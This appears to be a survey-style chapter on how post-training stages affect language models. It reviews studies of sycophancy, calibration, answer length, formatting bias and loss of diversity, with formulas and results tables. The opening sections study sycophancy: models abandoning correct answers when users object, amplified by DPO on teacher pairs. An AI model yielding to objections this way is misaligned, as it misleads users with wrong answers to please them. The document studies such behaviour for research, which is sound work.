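Preference data can make a model more sycophantic even when the data doesn't reward agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues showed this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They chose 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

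The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through RL. Blank and colleagues varied the objective and the data to find out which caused the rise.

The DPO data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one part, which followed delta learning, Qwen3-32B wrote all the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. In the other, GPT-4.1 selected answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy, while training on the delta-learning pairs alone brought the sycophancy rate to 35%. Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on the delta-learning pairs, making the smaller model's answers the preferred ones. With the prompts, answers and objective unchanged, the rate fell to 0.6%, far below its level after SFT.

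The explanation lies in the two teachers. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, and Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(x, y) = log( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the teachers give to the answer. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution for preference tuning gives a student with

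π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) )^(1/β)

DPO therefore makes an answer more likely wherever the model that wrote the chosen answers would give it more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. The student learns how these two teachers differ, including in ways that nobody meant to reward. To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. For each pair, they divided the chosen-answer teacher's sycophancy rate by the other teacher's, took the natural logarithm, and compared the result with the student's own sycophancy. This log ratio is 3.1 for the original Qwen pair, −3.1 with the labels swapped, and zero for two equally sycophantic teachers. It accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' sycophancy.

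The formula is exact only for the prompts in the training data, and those contain almost no objections from users. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user made a factual correction, and in none of them did the model give up a correct answer. The sycophancy must therefore have generalised from ordinary requests. Apparently, training the student to write more like Qwen3-32B than like Qwen3-0.6B on those requests also makes it behave more like Qwen3-32B when a user objects.

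Blank and colleagues also checked whether the pairs rewarded agreement in the way Shapira and colleagues describe. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, it was the chosen answer 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. Taken at face value, these data reward correcting the user's mistakes. A developer could therefore inspect every pair for flattery and find nothing wrong, but DPO's implicit reward could still favour giving in to objections, so these results don't refute the amplification formula.

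Filtering failed for the same reason. Blank and colleagues ranked training examples by how closely their effect on the model's internal activity matched the unwanted change. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 examples had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Random samples of the delta-learning pairs had to contain at least 75,000 examples to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset, which suggests that each pair carries a very small part of the signal.

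SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy. Both methods used the same prompts and chosen answers, so this is good evidence that the preference objective itself also has an effect. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, matched or exceeded DPO. Imitating a sycophantic teacher therefore passes on some of its sycophancy, but contrasting its answers with those of a less sycophantic model passes on much more.

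The DPO stage doesn't always have this effect. In the official 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. GPT judges had selected that model's preference pairs from answers by a varied pool of models, including the one being trained. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy. They recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest a varied pool as a practical way to do this.

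Their result leaves open whether the teachers' sycophancy causes the effect. Larger teachers were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio of their sycophancy rates may partly reflect a difference in ability. Comparing teachers of equal ability but different sycophancy would separate the two. The test also starts only from correct answers, so the student with a rate of 0.6% might keep its wrong answers under pressure too. Checking this would require tests in which users object to its mistakes.

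## Which stage makes a model overconfident?

Base models are usually well calibrated, so, for example, about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. Preference tuning and RLVR often make a model overconfident, because the usual rewards don't depend on whether its confidence is justified. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should do less harm, but in practice its effect varies with the training data and how researchers measure confidence.

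### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions.

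| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. A low ECE does not by itself make confidence scores useful. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would be zero, because 69 of the 100 answers are correct. But nobody could use those scores to pick out the wrong answers.

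Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.64 for the model in the table and 0.5 for the one that always reports 0.69. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can therefore inflate every confidence by the same amount without changing its AUROC.

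Researchers also disagree about what to count as the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability the model gives to each option's token. This is harder for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. In a test called P(True), researchers ask the model whether a given answer is correct and record the probability of the token "true".

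These measures can give very different results for the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model's ECE was 0.10 using the probabilities of the option letters, 0.04 using P(True) and 0.52 using stated percentages. A base model's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated even when its stated confidence, the only kind most users see, is not.

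### Why the training loss matters

Suppose that a model cannot tell apart a certain group of questions. It gives answer A to 70% of them and answer B to the rest, but A is correct only 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average loss in pretraining or SFT is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

Reducing the probability of A to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Minimising forward KL makes the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They argue that pretraining will probably make any improvement that is easy to learn.

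Now suppose that training rewards correct answers with 1 point and wrong ones with 0. If the model gives answer A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

The average reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers A and earns 0.60 points. Giving each answer as often as it is correct earns only 0.52. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer in every sample, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this shift but does not prevent it. For a reference model that gives A with probability 0.6, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives A with probability 0.92.

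Xie, Liu and Yao note in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) that DPO doesn't tie a model's probabilities to its accuracy either, because its loss depends only on how two answers compare. RLHF has a further problem if its reward model favours confident answers whether or not they are correct, a bias Leng and colleagues reported in 2025.

The argument for SFT holds only if the loss is low on new questions as well as on the training examples, and if the new questions resemble the training data. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident because they don't meet the first condition, as their developers often continue training after the loss on test data has started to rise. SFT on a small dataset for many epochs could have the same effect.

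Good calibration, measured by agreement among samples, also requires the model to be able to predict roughly how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. This is easy for a question about the capital of France, but harder for a mathematics problem the model has to work through. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect step-by-step reasoning to spoil calibration even in base models.

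### Base models and their post-trained versions

The usual sources for the claim that RLHF harms calibration are Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), and both concern multiple-choice questions. Few developers have published calibration figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

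Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they used step-by-step reasoning. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 samples contained it. Calibration error can therefore increase when a model becomes more accurate.

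Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four options. They tested each post-trained model with and without the chat template to see whether the conversational format caused the overconfidence. The table gives each version's ECE.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
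|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat template added another 0.03. The template matters partly because models are more confident in an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how confident it was in them. Confidence averaged 16 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn when measured by P(True), and 27 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "very high". The researchers supplied all of the answers, including the wrong ones, so the difference comes from where the answer appeared,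 not from any work the model did to reach it.

These comparisons show that post-training as a whole harms calibration, but not which part of it does so. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages in one family of models based on Mistral 7B. The version trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. The result matches their theory's prediction, but it comes from a single family, and the DPO stage changed the data as well as the objective. They also say that the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or RL, which is weaker than saying that these methods must destroy it.

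### SFT, GRPO and DPO from the same starting model

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one each with SFT, GRPO and DPO, using the same training questions and number of steps. They tested the models on seven tasks, including news classification, common-sense questions, trivia and school mathematics. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

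| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was by far the best on both measures of confidence. But GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE, and only DPO's AUROC got worse, so the abstract's claim that they "degraded confidence reliability" is true only of that one result. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often. This doesn't explain the results on trivia questions without supporting documents, where DPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell by about one point.

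Each method's effect is clearer in the trivia results. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. Each cell below gives a group's average confidence, then its accuracy.

| Group (1 = least confident) | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 / 21% | 0.17 / 8% | 0.00 / 14% | 0.00 / 16% |
| 4 | 0.98 / 34% | 0.31 / 23% | 0.00 / 30% | 0.00 / 27% |
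| 5 | 1.00 / 45% | 0.46 / 44% | 0.01 / 44% | 0.29 / 42% |
| 6 | 1.00 / 59% | 0.64 / 64% | 0.96 / 67% | 1.00 / 62% |
| 8 | 1.00 / 82% | 0.86 / 91% | 1.00 / 89% | 1.00 / 87% |

After GRPO, the model's confidence jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passed 50%, so it was far too doubtful about answers just below that point and too sure of those just above it. The reward explains this well. In part of the training, the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, and it earned 1 point under GRPO for a correct judgement. The best policy is then to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. SFT on the same examples instead rewards a probability of 0.44 for answers that are right 44% of the time.

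These self-evaluation examples also mean that Xie and colleagues did not test ordinary SFT. They trained the model to label answers as correct or incorrect with "Yes" or "No", then measured its confidence from the same two words. The training questions came from the training sets of the benchmarks used in the test, so the test questions closely resembled them. Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations does not directly train a model to judge its answers or to handle questions like those in the test.

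The experiment also started from a model already trained with RL, since Qwen3's developers had used GRPO in its last training stage. The results show that suitable SFT can repair a model's calibration after RL, and Xie and colleagues recommend such SFT as a final step. Testing whether SFT preserves a base model's calibration would require starting from the base model.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DPO. For trivia and mathematics, the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, so the pairs trained the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty one, but not to a plausible wrong one.

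Better calibration can give developers more control over how often a model searches for information. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

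### What ordinary SFT does to confidence

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested SFT without any examples designed to improve calibration. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, reading-comprehension questions and school mathematics. They applied 12 confidence scores to each of the 18 combinations of model and task, for a total of 216 configurations. After SFT, calibration was worse in 112 configurations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of those that got worse and 47 of those that improved. The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before SFT.

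This result doesn't directly contradict Xie and colleagues' ECE results, because the study used a different measure, the prediction–rejection ratio:

PRR = (A_conf − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

Each A summarises the average quality of the answers that remain as one discards more of them. In A_conf the least confident answers are discarded first, in A_random the order is random, and in A_best the worst answers are discarded first. Like AUROC, PRR measures how the answers are ranked, so a model could become very overconfident without changing its PRR.

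The nearly even split may also be partly an artefact. One of the 12 scores is the average probability of the tokens in an answer, and another is their average entropy, which is high when the model is uncertain. In BART's translations, PRR rose by 0.209 for average probability and fell by 0.208 for average entropy. The two changes are nearly equal and opposite in all 18 combinations. This would happen if the researchers did not reverse the sign of the entropy score, so that the same improvement counted as a gain on one score and a loss on the other. The ranking by average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

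The study's results for individual questions are more informative about overconfidence. SFT tended to raise token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not they had improved. With Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while the answer got worse on 51% of questions, and confidence fell while the answer improved on only 12%. The paper suggests that token probability partly reflects how similar an output is to the training data, which SFT can increase without making the answer more accurate. When the researchers instead measured confidence by agreement among repeated outputs, the models tended to become underconfident.

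Other researchers also attribute some of the overconfidence to SFT. Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3 through its training stages and counted its high-confidence errors, keeping answer length nearly constant. SFT raised their share from 0.28% to 1.16%, or from 63 errors to 258. Across Mistral and Llama models, DPO and RLVR increased such errors by up to 13.7 times.

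However, a count of confident errors can mislead, because it also increases when a model becomes confident more often. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence will get about 50 wrong. If further training lets it give 5,000 answers with the same confidence, it will make about 250 confident errors and still be perfectly calibrated. The Tülu 3 figures show that SFT made confident mistakes more common, which matters to users, but measuring calibration would also require counting the confident answers that were right.

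### RLVR and rewards for accurate confidence

RLVR removes the influence of human taste, but the usual reward still doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, with GRPO on mathematics. Its average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

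Because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, they also calculated a version that includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. RLVR therefore made the model more overconfident, but most of the overconfidence was there before RLVR.

Ma and colleagues go further and claim to prove that every optimal model under a correctness reward puts all its probability on a single correct answer. Their proof shows only that such a model is one of the optimal ones, and a model that divides its probability among several correct answers earns the same reward. A model that is certain of correct answers is overconfident only if it is equally certain when it gets new questions wrong.

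A developer can change the reward so that it depends on confidence. Damani and colleagues at MIT did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

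p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. That average is p², so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer is right 60% of the time, claiming certainty gives an average reward of 0.20, and stating a confidence of 0.6 gives 0.36. Under the ordinary reward for correctness, both give 0.60. The penalty for guessing described in the discussion of honesty works similarly, but it only teaches a model when to answer and when to abstain.

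The logarithmic score, which gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, also favours stating q = p. But under this score, a model that is right 60% of the time would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 points on average, while it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason RLCR uses the Brier score, which never subtracts more than one point.

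Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR made their model better calibrated than GRPO did, but less accurate. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, because changes that make an overconfident model more accurate also tend to make it more confident.

Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and uses each reward to update only the corresponding tokens. It also compares confidence with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem. If five of eight attempts are correct, the model's estimated chance of success is 0.625, which is a steadier target than the 1 or 0 from a single attempt. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026)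 also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

RLCR trains the confidence number the model writes, which may not match other measures of its confidence. With the two answers from the earlier example, the model earns an average of 0.36 points for answer A and 0.16 for answer B if it states its confidence correctly each time. It therefore scores highest by giving A in all 50 samples and stating 60% confidence each time. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but by Nakkiran and colleagues' measure the model would be 100% confident and wrong 40% of the time.

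## Which stage gives answers their style, format and sameness?

SFT gives an assistant its default style, because it trains the model to reproduce the length, layout and tone of its example answers. Preference tuning then strengthens the features that judges favour, which often include length, lists and bold type. Both stages can also make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. In Olmo 3, which stage reduced variety the most depended on the training data and the task.

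If 30% of the example answers to some kind of request contain a bulleted list, SFT moves the model towards using a list about 30% of the time. LIMA's claim that alignment teaches format refers to this kind of learning. If a reward model then scores every answer with a list 0.2 points above every answer without one, the closed-form solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.2 / β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 7.4, which raises the share of answers with a list from 30% to 76%. A slight preference among the judges can therefore change a model's style a great deal. As with sycophancy, a rare habit gains far fewer percentage points, and the same reward would raise a share of 1% to only 7%.

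### Longer answers

Answers tend to get longer during RLHF, and early researchers largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences).

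They sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each group. Answers in the same group have nearly the same length, so

share of the gain not due to length = average gain within groups / total gain

They also trained models without a reward model, using the reward 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

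| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT: PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT: longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

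The 2% for WebGPT is the least reliable figure in the table, because PPO lengthened those answers so much that few were similar in length to the SFT model's. With triple the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as a reward model trained on preferences, which suggests that those reward models had learned little else that the annotators valued. But the annotators weren't simply choosing longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary SFT answer, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. When they removed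 the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

*A Long Way to Go* traces the bias toward longer answers mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, brought it down to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which answer annotators preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the same balancing left a correlation of 0.62, so it doesn't always stop a reward model from favouring length.

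Some of the extra length brought no benefit. Rescaling the rewards during PPO cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the annotators preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary PPO answers 49% of the time. On the other two datasets, rescaling reduced quality somewhat.

A developer can also build a charge for length into DPO, as Park, Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2024. If each token costs α points of reward, the derivation of DPO gives this loss for a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b:

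−log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) + α(|a| − |b|) )

Here |a| and |b| are the answers' lengths in tokens. If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the last term already accounts for one point of its lead, so the pair starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. The length controls in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs make a similar correction in the data.

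### Bold type, lists and emoji

Length is easy to count, but a judge's preference for formatting is harder to separate from the quality of the content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) separated the two by taking answers that contained a format, such as bold type, and removing it to make a second version with the same content. They made 200 such pairs for each format. An unbiased judge would pick the formatted version about half the time.

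| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

All the judges except GPT-4 Turbo are open models. Zephyr-Beta is a DPO-trained chat model, and its score for an answer is the implicit reward, log(π / π₀).

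Six of the seven judges preferred bold type, often by a very large margin. Five preferred lists and the other two had no preference, while the judges disagreed sharply about emoji. In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, human users favoured longer answers, bold type and lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emoji. A developer who lets GPT-4 choose the preferred answers may therefore get an assistant that uses more emoji than people want.

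Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data designed to remove several biases, though not formatting in particular. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX, but a stronger preference for lists.

The researchers tested how many biased examples it takes to make a reward model favour bold type and lists. They removed every pair containing either from the UltraFeedback dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version won.

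| Biased pairs added, as a share of the dataset | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. The design made it easy for so few pairs to influence the reward model. The filtered data contained no losing answers with lists, so nothing contradicted the added pairs, and the test pairs came from the same editing process as the added pairs. In an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in many winning and losing answers, 100 pairs would probably have less effect.

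Zhang and colleagues then used reward models of this kind to choose DPO pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more after DPO with every reward model they tried, including the one trained on the filtered data, which had not scored lists higher in the editing test. Perhaps that reward model gave higher scores to something that tends to accompany lists, such as length or better organisation.

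Repeated rounds of training made the effect stronger. Starting from an SFT model with much lighter formatting, the researchers compared a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the current model wrote new answers and a biased reward model ranked them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as the one trained on all 60,000, and the later rounds increased it further. PPO also had a stronger effect than the single round of DPO. Adding bold type is easier for a model than improving its content, and on-policy training gives it repeated chances to learn this.

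Deleting all the formatted answers is an expensive remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at predicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method that Chen and colleagues had developed for length. The reward model produces two scores, r_q for quality and r_f for format, and learns to predict preferences from their sum. An added loss discourages correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting n, and encourages it for the format score:

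|corr(r_q, n)| − corr(r_f, n)

A developer can then train the language model on r_q alone. With this method, the reward model's preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. In each of the four categories of RewardBench, a test for reward models, its accuracy either improved or fell by no more than about a point.

### Audits of preference data

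Editing experiments find only the biases that researchers think to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search for biases automatically with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation into separate features, ideally ones that a person can name. They distinguish the preferences that a dataset could measure from those that annotators expressed. If no answer contains a list, the data can't show whether annotators prefer lists. Similarly, pairs that differ in style but not in values can teach a model little about values.

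*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, examined six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts explained much of the signal. One was answering in several paragraphs with headers.

Such a feature could predict people's choices without causing them. People may prefer an answer with headers because it covers more of the topic, and a reward model could still learn to reward the headers. An audit can identify a suspicious feature, and developers can then run an editing experiment to test whether judges favour it when the content stays the same.

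### Does RLHF make answers more alike?

A model's answers can also become similar in content. The best-known evidence that RLHF causes this comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then with PPO. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the reward model selects one. For instruction-following, they used existing models trained in a similar way.

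GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's answers to the SFT model's on every test, including one on news articles, which the summarising models had not been trained on. The claim that RLHF generalises better is based on these results, but they only partly support it. In summarisation, both models' performance fell by about the same amount when the test moved from Reddit to news, so RLHF kept its lead but did not cope better with the change. RLHF did cope better with the hardest instruction-following test, in which each request contained several steps.

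To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they contradicted one another about as often. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model, but its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures work better on short texts.

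The exact solution of the RLHF objective implies that a stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. In the experiment, however, a stronger penalty reduced both quality and variety, so some of the loss of variety may come from how PPO trains a model in practice.

### The Olmo 3 diversity study

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model, which Kirk and colleagues had left out when comparing the variety of models' answers. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from the Think branch, three from Instruct and six from RL-Zero. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction-following, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before comparing answers.

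Their main measure uses another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For K answers,

diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of the K answers)

A value of zero means that the answers have the same representation. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

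| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same recipe on different data. The Think SFT set had about 2.3 million examples from two reasoning teachers. The Instruct set was about as large but drew on a broader range of sources and left out the written reasoning. If SFT reproduces the variety in its examples, a model trained on two teachers with similar outputs should give less varied answers.

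The figure of −38 for Instruct is the change from the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint had kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The SFT loss alone therefore can't explain the narrowing, since diversity fell in the first round of SFT and rose in the second under the same loss.

DPO then removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, which already had little. But the DPO datasets also differed, because Instruct's added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. Training both SFT checkpoints on the same pairs would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

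The average over 15 tasks hides large differences between tasks. These are the changes in the Instruct branch on four of them, calculated from the study's scores, again as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Task | SFT (both rounds) | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School mathematics | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 |

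DPO appears to cause the sameness in news summaries. But even in the branch with the broader data, SFT caused most of the loss of variety on stories and contested topics, where variety matters most.

The final Think model's stories narrowed in meaning, with diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even as their score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The stage that appears responsible for sameness can therefore depend on the measure used. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the variety of individual tokens and of whole answers differently.

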